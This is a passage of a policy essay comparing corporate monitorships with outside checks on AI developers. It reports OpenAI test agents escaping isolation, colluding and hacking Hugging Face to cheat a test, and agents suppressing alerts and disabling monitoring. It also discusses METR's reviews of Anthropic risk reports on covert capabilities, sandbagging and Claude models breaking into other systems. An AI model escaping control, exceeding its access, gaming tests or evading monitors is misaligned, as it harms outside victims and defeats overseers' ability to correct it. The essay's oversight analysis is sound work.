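*Crime and Punishment* (Shirley 2023) compares listed American companies that settled federal prosecutions from 2003 to 2018 through DPAs or NPAs with those that pleaded guilty. After signing a DPA or NPA, companies were less likely to face another criminal prosecution or an SEC case over their accounts, and Shirley found no similar improvement after guilty pleas. But companies with DPAs or NPAs were more likely to break federal, state or local regulations later than companies that pleaded guilty.

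These results could fit together if the required reforms target serious crime but not everyday rule-breaking. They may also reflect prosecutors' choices, since prosecutors might offer DPAs to companies that already seemed unlikely to commit another crime. DPAs are more likely than guilty pleas to include a monitor, but Shirley's comparison can't separate the monitor's effect from the effects of the other terms. Shirley also describes a 2022 study by Files and co-authors, which found that auditors charged lower fees to companies with monitors and that those companies' financial reports gained credibility. That suggests outsiders valued the monitors, but an auditor may trust a company's accounts more without knowing anything about its factories.

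A preliminary paper by De Franco, Small and Wahid (2019), *The Effect of Deferred Prosecution Agreements on Firm Performance*, compared 109 companies that had signed deferred prosecution or non-prosecution agreements with 496 that the government had prosecuted. After three years, the companies that had signed agreements had stock returns 21.4 percentage points lower, sales growth 11.2 points lower and employee growth 11.0 points lower than the prosecuted companies.

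This result is awkward for prosecutors, who justify these agreements partly as sparing employees and shareholders the harm of a conviction. But prosecutors offer them partly because they expect a conviction to do unusual damage to a company, so the two groups may have differed from the start. Also, the paper measures stock returns, sales and jobs, which can fall while a company becomes more law-abiding.

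Critics of the agreements often cite repeat offenders. *Soft on Corporate Crime*, a report by the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen that used data up to mid-2019, identified 38 companies that faced another federal criminal case after signing a DPA or NPA, including HSBC and Standard Chartered. Twelve of the 38 faced the new case before an earlier agreement had expired, and another nine within 18 months after it ended. The Justice Department had acted on a breach only seven times across 535 agreements, extending the agreement in four cases and prosecuting in three.

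The report shows that these agreements often fail to stop large companies from offending again, and that prosecutors rarely enforced the companies' promise to obey the law. It can't show that convictions would have worked better, because it has no comparison group. Nearly all 38 companies were among the largest in the world, and a bank with 200,000 employees has many more chances to break the law than a firm with 200. Most of the agreements had no monitor.

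### What companies and monitors told interviewers

The Government Accountability Office's *Corporate Crime* (2009) reports that 8 of 13 companies questioned had complaints about their monitors, mostly about cost or the amount of work. One said that 20 to 30 lawyers were billing it each day, and that the monitor's team had attended a community service meeting although the case was about securities fraud. Another said its monitor filed none of the required twice-yearly reports in the first two years, then ran up large bills catching up. Three companies knew they could complain to the Justice Department but were reluctant to because they feared repercussions.

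Eight companies disclosed the total cost of their monitorships, which ranged from $200,000 to $38.7 million. Only two cost more than $10 million. These figures are well below Gallo and colleagues' later estimate, but eight companies are too few to show what monitors typically cost, even at the time. The interviews help explain how a monitorship can go wrong, but they come mostly from one side. A company's complaint that its monitor did too much may mean the monitor was being thorough.

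In a second report that December, GAO found that the Justice Department had no way of measuring whether the agreements worked. GAO suggested tracking whether companies committed the same crime again and whether they carried out the terms. The department then began an annual report that counted how many agreements had ended successfully or unsuccessfully, and GAO marked its recommendation as implemented. But completing an agreement is a poor measure of reform. HSBC, for example, completed its DPA while its monitor still believed that the bank was not managing financial crime risk adequately in some areas.

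Ford and Hess, in *Can Corporate Monitorships Improve Corporate Compliance?*, interviewed monitors, regulators and compliance consultants. They concluded that monitorships were much less ambitious in practice than the government's statements suggested, and were at risk of not consistently achieving their goals. They traced this to decisions about how broad the monitor's job should be, whom to appoint, how the monitor worked and what happened afterwards.

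Ford and Hess also describe an earlier form of monitoring, in which courts from the 1980s put trustees into labor unions that organized crime had taken over. Nearly all the trustees were former prosecutors, and some succeeded while others failed. They published no reports and seldom spoke to each other, so each had to work out a strategy alone. Corporate monitors still work under much the same secrecy, which may be one reason prior experience seems to matter. Interviews like these can suggest why monitorships disappoint, but they can't show how often they do.

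### Minor breaches and rare disasters

All the studies that count misconduct include only cases that an authority discovered and penalized. A monitor could lower the count by preventing violations, or raise it by finding ones that would otherwise have stayed hidden. A company that got better at concealing misconduct would look the same in the data as one that had reformed. Garrett and Mitchell argue that companies avoid testing their own compliance programs, which is one reason to expect that many violations go unrecorded.

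The count also gives every violation equal weight, so a safety lapse that brings a small fine counts as much as a fraud that kills hundreds of people. Employment cases made up 37 percent of the violations in Gallo and colleagues' data, environmental cases 25 percent, foreign bribery 2 percent, and accounting violations less than 1 percent. The researchers did check whether later penalties were smaller at companies that had had monitors, which would suggest less serious misconduct, and found no evidence that they were.

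Fewer minor breaches may or may not mean that a company is more careful. Volkswagen could have had a perfect record on wages and workplace safety while its engineers were improving the device that cheated emissions tests.

A study of this size is too small to measure directly how monitors affect the risk of catastrophe. The 59 monitorships add up to about 150 years of monitoring. If one company in a hundred has a catastrophe each year, the whole group would be expected to have one or two. If monitors cut the risk in half, the expected number would fall to slightly less than one. The study couldn't distinguish that difference from chance, even though halving the risk would be a major benefit. This matters for AI developers because their safety frameworks deal largely with dangers that are rare or have never occurred.

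### Oakland's police

Corporate monitorships usually end on a date set in the settlement, but federal oversight of the police in Oakland, California, continued until a judge was satisfied. It began in 2003, after a rookie officer reported that a group of colleagues was abusing its power. The city had to complete 51 reforms and report on its progress to a monitor and the judge. The oversight lasted 23 years, during which the department had 16 chiefs.

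In May 2026 the monitor reported that the Oakland police department had met all 51 requirements for the first time, according to ABC News' *Judge ends federal oversight of Oakland police department after 23 years* (2026). By September the department was again failing one of them, which was to finish 85 percent of investigations into serious misconduct within 180 days. The police chief said many of the late cases were complex shootings by officers. Some civil rights groups asked Judge William Orrick to wait at least another year, but he ended the oversight on 29 September, and the plaintiffs' lawyers did not object.

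The department missed a deadline target within four months of full compliance, while the monitor was still there, so even a very long monitorship may not make every improvement last. One missed target doesn't undo two decades of reform, and this was a single police department rather than a company. The public knows about the miss because the department had a numerical target and the monitor published the result. Some local groups now want a stronger role for the Oakland Police Commission, a civilian body that voters created in 2016 and that remains now that the monitor has gone.

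## OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an online platform where developers share AI models and data. California sued OpenAI four months later. The suit could lead to a court order on how the company tests its models, and a monitor could then check whether OpenAI obeys the order.

### The attack and the missed warnings

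OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit security flaws. It ran them as agents, which are AI systems that work through a task by themselves using tools such as a web browser, and it meant to keep them in isolated test environments. The agents escaped onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to the test. Jackson and Ford reported in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (2026) that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages without permission and about 700 joined the attack. The agents took some private data from Hugging Face and later gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own research network.

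OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, published in August 2026, attributes the attack mainly to a research model that the company never planned to release. OpenAI also admits that it missed warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent posting messages and reaching the internet against the rules. In early July, the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. The leaders who handled that outage did not grasp what the team had seen in May. They therefore repaired the service and restarted the tests, and the attack on Hugging Face began within days.

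California says OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face, but OpenAI gives a different account. According to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems, and OpenAI got in touch the next day only as a worried customer. On 19 July, activity inside OpenAI's network triggered one of its own alarms, and on 20 July the two companies worked out that they were probably investigating the same intruder. Even by OpenAI's account, the alarm came eight days after its agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers.

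### California's suit

On 16 November 2026 Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, and OpenAI Group, the business it controls. He filed the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* in San Francisco Superior Court. No court has ruled on his allegations.

Bonta's first legal claim is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning conduct that endangers the community at large, because an escaped agent could attack any computer connected to the internet. His second is that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. He alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested models under strict control and constant oversight, while it knowingly ran dangerous models in a flawed environment.

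He also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". This is the claim closest to a monitor's work. To prove it, he will have to identify a particular rule and a test that broke it.

Bonta says OpenAI recently admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. He told reporters that the incidents involved access to other organizations' networks and websites, according to a CNBC report quoted in Slashdot's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face, Other AI Model Loss of Control* (2026). The count gives little indication of severity, because an agent that opens a forbidden web page and one that steals passwords might each add one to the total.

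Bonta says OpenAI refused to supply the details needed to tell such cases apart. He alleges that it answered his subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI may have had reason for caution, since an exact account of how an agent broke into a system could help someone repeat the attack. The Justice Department made a similar argument when it called the report on HSBC a "road map" for criminals. But that risk is a better reason to withhold details from the public than from an attorney general, who can receive them in confidence.

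OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singles out one company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards, and that it would keep working with Bonta's office, as Boone reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

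Pusateri has a point about the industry. Four days before Bonta sued, four advocacy groups sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX in the same court under the same law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites, among other incidents, a false report that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police. But if OpenAI broke its own rules or misled the public about them, its competitors' failures would not excuse that.

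### What California wants from the court

On the first page of the complaint, Bonta asks for abatement (an order to end the nuisance), an injunction, civil penalties and other equitable relief. He also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the practices he calls risky, Boone reports. That page does not mention a monitor or regular reporting to an outsider. A judge could still order both, because the Unfair Competition Law lets courts make whatever orders are necessary to prevent the unlawful practice. Those orders can include appointing a receiver, who takes control of a company's property, which is a more drastic step than appointing a monitor.

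The injunction will probably matter more than the penalties. The law allows up to $2,500 per violation. If the court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations, the maximum would be $200,000, a trivial amount for OpenAI. The total could be far larger if the court counted a separate violation for every customer who read a misleading promise.

### Two earlier commitments

California already had some influence over OpenAI's safety practices. OpenAI began as a charity, so it needed the state attorney general's consent to reorganize. In October 2025, after investigating for a year and a half, Attorney General Bonta announced that he had won concessions, including that "safety will be prioritized" (California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025)). Under the agreement, a safety committee of the OpenAI foundation's board can require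 safeguards and stop OpenAI from releasing a model.

The Hugging Face attack exposes a weakness in this arrangement. The model behind it was for internal research, so there was no release to stop. A committee that reviews each model shortly before launch might never have looked at it.

The other commitment comes from SB 53, a California law in force since January 2026. It requires the largest frontier AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, which only the attorney general can sue for. The framework must cover the risks of models that a company uses internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight. Developers also may not make false or misleading statements about whether they follow their frameworks. Breaking some safety promises is therefore illegal, though SB 53 does not cover every internal rule on how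 to run a test.

In the framework it published in April 2025, OpenAI promised to have safeguards for a model with "critical" capabilities even while still developing it. AI safety experts thought the attack showed that OpenAI's models had reached that level in cybersecurity, according to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*. OpenAI has said only that its later Astra models "may" have reached it. If the July model was already critical, testing it without adequate safeguards could have violated SB 53. But OpenAI classifies its own models, so an outsider would need to see the test results and the discussion of them to check a classification.

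OpenAI has been in a similar dispute before. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused it of violating SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's framework seemed to require. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only for models that could also work alone for long periods, and that this one could not. A monitor can't settle such a dispute by collecting more evidence, because the two sides disagree about what the framework means.

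SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around its developer's controls also counts, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. So OpenAI could argue that it had no duty to report many of the 80 incidents, even those in which agents entered other people's systems.

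### The prosecutors' three questions

The Justice Department's three questions about design, authority and results help separate what the public knows about OpenAI from what it doesn't, though a California judge hearing a civil case does not have to use them.

| Question | Evidence that would answer it | What is public | What only an insider could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the program well designed? | A risk assessment that covers experimental models as well as released ones | OpenAI did not extend its production safeguards to all internal tests | Whether anyone assessed that risk beforehand, and who accepted it |
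| Does it have authority to halt a test? | Rules on who can stop and restart a test, and records of people doing so | OpenAI announced clearer rules in August | Whether anyone wanted to stop the tests in May or July, and who overruled them |
| Can staff raise concerns? | Their reports, the replies, and their later pay and promotions | A team noticed forbidden activity in late May | Whether the team reported it, to whom, and what happened next |
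| Does it work? Incident logs | A full log with dates, severity and response | The total of more than 80 that Bonta reports | The log, and whether it is complete |
| Does it work? Root-cause analysis | An explanation of why the controls failed and why nobody acted on the warnings | OpenAI's report and a short outside investigation | Interviews, emails and raw records from before the attack |

On design, OpenAI had a reason to remove some safeguards. To learn what a model can do at its worst, a company has to test it without the filters that would make it refuse. The company should then replace those filters with another safeguard, and OpenAI relied on isolation. It had software that reads a model's written reasoning and alerts staff to trouble, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI calculates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before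 the agents breached Hugging Face. That calculation was made in hindsight, but it suggests that OpenAI already knew how to build the missing control.

OpenAI's new rules on authority are more specific than its old promises. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI aims to notify them within 30 minutes of spotting the activity, so an agent could still run for about an hour after being spotted. Prosecutors would want an example of safety staff stopping a test over researchers' objections. OpenAI did pause some training after the attack and kept its largest planned run on hold, but stopping is easier after a public disaster.

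The best way to examine how OpenAI treats concerns is to look at what happened within the team that noticed the forbidden activity in May. Its members may have warned their superiors and been ignored, as Volkswagen's engineers were. Or they may not have known whom to tell, or may have thought the behavior was only a curiosity. Better escalation rules would help in the last two cases but might do nothing in the first. SB 53 protects employees who work on these risks if they report serious dangers, and requires large developers to offer an anonymous internal channel. A monitor could follow a few reports through that channel and compare what happened to the people who made them with what happened to their colleagues.

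An incident log is useful only if it is complete. Suppose a monitor takes one month of network records and finds 30 occasions when a test agent reached an outside address it should not have. If OpenAI's log contains only 22 of them, the company is missing more than a quarter of its incidents, and its total of 80 is probably too low. The monitor would also have to check whether the agents had altered the records, a problem bank monitors never faced with the payments they reviewed. Bonta notes that OpenAI reported in October that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

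### How independent was the investigation?

Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating the agents' behavior (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). OpenAI did not pay them, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, so they were more financially independent than a monitor. They said OpenAI's redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise.

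However, OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at events from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). This period leaves out the warnings in May and the decision to restart the tests in early July. The investigators could explain how the agents cooperated but had little opportunity to explain why OpenAI's managers missed the signs. PwC had a similar problem at Facebook, where management's description of the privacy program set the limits of the assessment.

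OpenAI's own report does cover the earlier events. It explains the models' behavior in detail: they had learned to cheat on tests, would not give up on tasks that seemed impossible, communicated without permission and adopted each other's goals. It contains much less about the company's managers. OpenAI admits weaknesses in how it escalated the early signs and says it is still reviewing what went wrong, so its root-cause analysis is unfinished by the prosecutors' standard.

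OpenAI's lawyers may control some of the missing evidence. The company says it retained outside experts, including the security firm CrowdStrike, "to assist counsel". It could therefore claim attorney-client privilege over part of their work, as Apple did when it gave its antitrust risk assessment to its lawyers.

METR wants outsiders to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with permission to run the models involved and examine their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR had already documented 44 incidents of agents misbehaving at several major developers. If OpenAI alone has had more than 80 losses of control, outsiders have probably seen only a fraction of the incidents, although the two counts use different definitions.

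### What an order would have to specify

If the court only told OpenAI to test its models safely, a monitor would have nothing to measure, and the judge would struggle to punish a breach. The August plan contains better material for an order, but much of it describes work in progress. OpenAI says in its blog post that it now requires monitoring for all training and tests in which its more capable models use tools, but in the technical report it says it is "ramping up" monitoring toward covering all such work. A monitor can check the first statement, while an order based on the second would let OpenAI comply for years without finishing.

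An order would first have to define which models and tests it covers, including models OpenAI never means to release. Suppose it requires monitoring of every test in which a model at or above a stated capability level can use tools. The monitor should build the list of tests from OpenAI's computing records, because researchers could leave some off a list they wrote themselves. If the records show 500 such tests in a month and only 460 have monitoring data, OpenAI broke the order 40 times.

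The order would also need to define a loss of control, or OpenAI could report fewer of them by reclassifying incidents. For each one, the order could require the company to record when it began, who noticed, how long the agent kept running, which outside systems it reached and who approved the restart. The agents under test must not be able to change these records. The order should also set a deadline for telling the monitor and any victim, and that deadline should apply whether or not anyone was hurt.

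The order must name the position that has authority to stop a run and require a deputy on duty at night. It should also say whether the head of research can overrule that person and, if so, require a written reason. The monitor could then test the rule without warning by staging 20 harmless escapes at different hours. If staff pause 13 within 30 minutes and miss two entirely, the court has evidence of how they respond in practice, which OpenAI can't rebut with a policy document.

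The monitor would need access for any of this to work. Bonta's office says it could not get details of the incidents even with subpoenas, so an order would have to give the monitor raw records, interviews and supervised use of the models from the start. The order should let OpenAI keep legal advice privileged but require it to hand over the facts its experts found. It should also specify which results the public may see. OpenAI could publish the number of incidents and the time it took to stop them without revealing how any agent escaped.

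OpenAI and California could write these terms into a settlement instead of waiting for a trial. OpenAI has pledged to hire an outside auditor, but a company can usually change or end an arrangement it makes voluntarily. If a court entered an order, OpenAI would need the judge's permission to do either.

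## Anthropic's risk report and METR's review of it

Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, publishes risk reports explaining why it thinks its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. In October 2026 METR, the nonprofit whose researchers helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, published a review of one section of Anthropic's August report. METR agreed that the risk was low but thought Anthropic's evidence was far from enough to show this. No settlement or court order required the review, so Anthropic could set the terms.

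### What Anthropic claimed

METR reviewed the section on misalignment, which means that a model has goals or tendencies its developer did not intend. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic makes eight claims, mainly about two models, Mythos 5 and one it calls only Model 2. Most concern what the models can do, what they are inclined to do, or whether Anthropic's safeguards would stop them.

Anthropic says its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", roughly the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. It considers it very unlikely that a model has severe, undetected misalignment that affects its behavior in every situation. It claims that the expected harm from hidden misalignment that appears only in some situations is low. It says its safeguards would be likely to prevent a catastrophe from this situational misalignment or from misalignment it already knows about, but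 only "somewhat likely" to prevent one if a model were secretly misaligned in every situation.

The safeguards include software that reviews records of what models have done inside the company. Other controls, such as isolated test environments and checks on code changes, can block an action.

Anthropic also lists ways it could be wrong. Models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, those capabilities might grow suddenly as models get larger, and models might recognize tests more often than it thinks. The section includes a review by Claude, which hardly counts as an independent check.

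### What METR could see

METR read the internal version of the report, including material that Anthropic withheld from the public. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say they relied solely on that document and call their review "relatively lightweight". They did not use staff interviews, raw records or new tests of the models, so they could judge whether the argument was coherent but had to take most of the facts on trust. A prosecutor who read only Northgate's own description of its payment controls would be in a similar position, and might never learn about the 48-hour setting.

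METR has had more information and access on other assignments. Before Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, METR received the company's scores on 212 benchmarks and its answers to a questionnaire, interviewed an employee, and had ten business days to try the model (METR, 2026). Anthropic also shared redacted and unredacted drafts, along with other material, for METR's first review of an Anthropic risk report, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

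Anthropic could have vetoed the October review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. METR made minor changes after Anthropic commented on a draft, and says none of them altered its conclusions. METR did the Mythos 5.1 work unpaid, but Anthropic could edit its summary before the two agreed on the final text.

### METR's conclusions

Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that catastrophic risk from misalignment was low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on alignment training and safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

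Anthropic and METR therefore agree mostly because of what the models can't yet do. This part of Anthropic's case is likely to stop being true first, since the company is working to make its models more capable. It also depends on tests that a misaligned model might distort by hiding what it can do. Such a model would perform worse in tests than in use, whereas Volkswagen's cars performed better in the laboratory than on the road.

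METR doubted Anthropic's monitoring partly because of examples found only in the internal report. Those examples led METR to think the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so people who read only the public version probably got too favorable an impression. Volkswagen's public and confidential reports may have differed in the same way. Even the public version of Anthropic's report disclosed lapses. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, lists a case of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources.

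In May, METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict on an earlier Anthropic report, in a section about the danger of AI automating research. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed if it had only Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because of its own tests of the model and the lack of any public sign that the model had automated a key field. METR also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". The error was small, but it made the survey look more reassuring than it was, and a reader of the summary could not have noticed it.

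### Six evaluators inside the company

Anthropic changed its terms for outside evaluators five days before METR published the October review, so the change was not a response to the review. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. Anthropic also said that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team works in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk staff. Anthropic gave up its veto, but it can still require redactions in certain categories of sensitive information, and it decides what falls into them.

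On 5 November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which assesses how much AI was speeding up research at the company. METR says that it could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that confidential details might help its rivals move faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

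So the October review was published without redactions but relied on one document, while the November assessment drew on far more evidence, most of which the public can't see. Anthropic has a serious reason for the redactions, because publishing a faster way to build AI could add to the danger. But the redactions mean readers have to trust METR's judgment, much as the public had to trust the Justice Department's judgment of HSBC.

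### METR and a corporate monitor

| | Monitor under a Justice Department settlement | METR's October review | METR's team inside Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Prosecutors choose from the company's candidates | Anthropic engaged METR | Anthropic chose METR |
| Duration | Usually two to five years | One review of one document | Continuing, from October 2026 |
| Access | Records, sites and staff, subject to privilege | Internal risk report | Similar to Anthropic's own risk staff |
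| Power to compel | None directly, but can report a refusal to prosecutors | None | None beyond what Anthropic allows |
| Follow-up | Repeated reviews, then a certification | None required | METR can keep checking while it has access |
| Publicity | Reports usually confidential | Published in full, though Anthropic had a veto | Published, with redactions |

SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too close to Anthropic, too small and too weak. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. It refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which would otherwise be expensive. It also received $10 million through a program funded by Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker whose main funders are investors in Anthropic. METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands.

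The complaint about money is the weakest of these. Unlike METR, a corporate monitor gets its entire fee from the company it reviews. METR also announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, so it could probably survive a quarrel with Anthropic. The social ties are harder to dismiss, because some of METR's staff might be unable to sign the certificate of independence that the Justice Department requires from monitor candidates.

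The staffing gap also matters, though more for monitoring a whole company than for reviewing one report. Volkswagen assembled 80 people just to handle its monitor's requests. Six evaluators at Anthropic have to choose carefully what to examine.

Anthropic has compared the arrangement with resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they supervise. SE Gyges objects that examiners work for a government and a bank can't opt out of them, whereas Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. This is the most important difference. METR has no regulator behind it, as Standard Chartered's monitor did. If Anthropic rejects a finding, METR can publish its disagreement. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

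METR's reviews have nevertheless had some effect. In March, METR (2026) reviewed an original Anthropic report on sabotage and a later revision, and expected the public version to change accordingly. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, describes a discovery that METR prompted indirectly. In July, Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and disclosed three cases in which Claude models broke into other organizations' systems. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, staff noticed that the search had missed some, which contained a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents of similar severity.

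Anthropic's staff saw that their own search had been incomplete when they had to assemble the evidence for an outsider, without METR having to ask a clever question. The case also supports METR's doubts about monitoring, because Anthropic took about seven months to find a real break-in by its own model.

### Following a framework and having a good one

An outsider can check whether a developer follows its safety framework or whether the framework is good enough. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) calls the first a compliance review and the second an adequacy review.

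Suppose a company's framework requires software to examine every session in which an AI agent works inside the company. A reviewer checks 500 sessions and finds that the software examined 490, so the company is following its rule 98 percent of the time. The reviewer then stages 50 sessions in which an agent tries to switch off an alarm. The software flags 18 of them, so the safeguard misses about two attempts in three even though the company almost always follows its rule.

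METR's October review was closer to an adequacy review. It assessed whether Anthropic's evidence and safeguards justified confidence that the risk was low, not whether staff had carried out each step of Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic had already committed to commissioning compliance reviews, as Homewood and colleagues note, and the October review does not replace them.

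Compliance came up more directly in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November with the assessment of AI research. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A framework uses thresholds like this to set when the developer should take more care. If a company can reasonably deny that it has reached one, an outsider can't easily prove a breach. The same problem arose in OpenAI's dispute with the Midas Project. Anthropic had also revised its threshold for automated AI research since its previous risk report, so a reviewer would have to establish which version applied on which date.

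A developer can do better in a compliance review by weakening its promises. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) recounts a dispute between Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, and Dario Amodei, its chief executive. Calvin complained that the third version of Anthropic's framework dropped commitments to slow down or stop on its own if it could not provide enough assurance about risk. Amodei defended the changes as necessary for flexibility. He may be right that a company can't plan for every case, but a company can't break a promise it has dropped, so a reviewer who checked only for breaches would find fewer of them.

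### Two ways to grade the review

Homewood and colleagues, who include someone from METR, describe three versions of a compliance review: minimalist, more ambitious and comprehensive. These versions offer a rough standard for judging METR's October review, although METR was not checking compliance.

They consider six kinds of reviewer: the Big Four accounting firms, AI evaluation firms such as METR, consultancies, AI auditors, security auditors and law firms. They rate evaluation firms high on AI expertise but low on experience of compliance reviews, and the Big Four the reverse. Their more ambitious version therefore pairs an evaluation firm with a Big Four firm, whereas the October review had only AI expertise. A METR researcher may know how a model could fool a test, while an accountant knows how to pick a sample that the company can't influence.

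The minimalist version uses documents about how the company is organized and governed as evidence. The more ambitious version adds internal reports and staff interviews, and the comprehensive version adds records of daily operations and technical material such as code and monitoring systems. METR had a detailed internal report but no interviews, so its review falls between the minimalist and more ambitious versions.

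METR does better on disclosure than even the comprehensive version, which makes only a summary public and gives detailed results to a few outsiders in private. METR published its whole review, but it could do so only because Anthropic didn't use its veto.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposed a different scale of four AI Assurance Levels. The lowest, AAL-1, is an audit of particular AI systems over a limited period. The highest, AAL-4, is continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. At higher levels, auditors get deeper access and rely less on the company's own statements.

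METR's October review belongs at the bottom of the AAL scale, arguably just below AAL-1. It covered particular models at one point in time, as an AAL-1 audit would, but METR did not test the models or check the report against the underlying records. If Anthropic had left a serious incident out of the report, METR would have had little chance of noticing. The team inside Anthropic should be able to reach a higher level, since it can look for evidence the company didn't select. It remains far from AAL-4 as long as Anthropic controls its access and decides what it may publish.

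### How quickly a review goes out of date

METR judged the risk to be low mainly because the models were not capable enough, so the conclusion needs updating as they improve. METR tracks capabilities with time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that time horizons, mostly on software tasks, are doubling about every 3.6 months.

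The Justice Department aims to select a monitor within 60 business days, or about 2.8 months, which is more than three-quarters of the time horizon's doubling time. A three-year monitorship spans ten doublings, enough to multiply the time horizon by 1,024.

| Period | Months | Doublings | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting a monitor | 2.8 | 0.8 | 1.7 times |
| From the models METR reviewed (15 July) to its review (20 October) | 3.2 | 0.9 | 1.8 times |
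| Monitor's first report, after 180 days | 5.9 | 1.6 | 3.1 times |
| Yearly compliance review | 12 | 3.3 | 10 times |
| Three-year monitorship | 36 | 10 | 1,024 times |

These figures extrapolate a trend and are not a forecast. The best public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's newer tasks, and ten more doublings would take that to more than 13 years of full-time work. Nobody knows whether the trend will last that long, and METR warns that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. A longer time horizon doesn't make a model more dangerous by the same factor.

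But even two or three doublings would make a monitor's job harder. HSBC's monitor could recommend a fix to the bank's transaction software one year and test it the next, because the bank was still moving money in much the same way. A monitor at an AI developer could write a work plan around one model, and by the first report staff might be using another with three times the time horizon. The monitor could still test whether people escalate alarms or keep proper records, but would have to repeat any test of whether the safeguards can contain the model.

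Homewood and colleagues suggest a review every 12 months for their two stronger versions, but also list event-triggered reviews as an option. A developer could commission a review whenever the time horizon of its best internal model had doubled since the last review. At the current rate of doubling, that would mean more than three reviews a year, with less time between them than most monitors take to deliver a first report.

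## Auditors for AI developers: the White House accord and the FRONTIER Act

METR has a team inside Anthropic at Anthropic's invitation. Anthropic and five other companies have promised the White House that each will hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would legally require outside checks of large developers. Under both the accord and the bill, the developer picks the firm that checks it, and critics of the bill want to change that.

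### The accord and its deadlines

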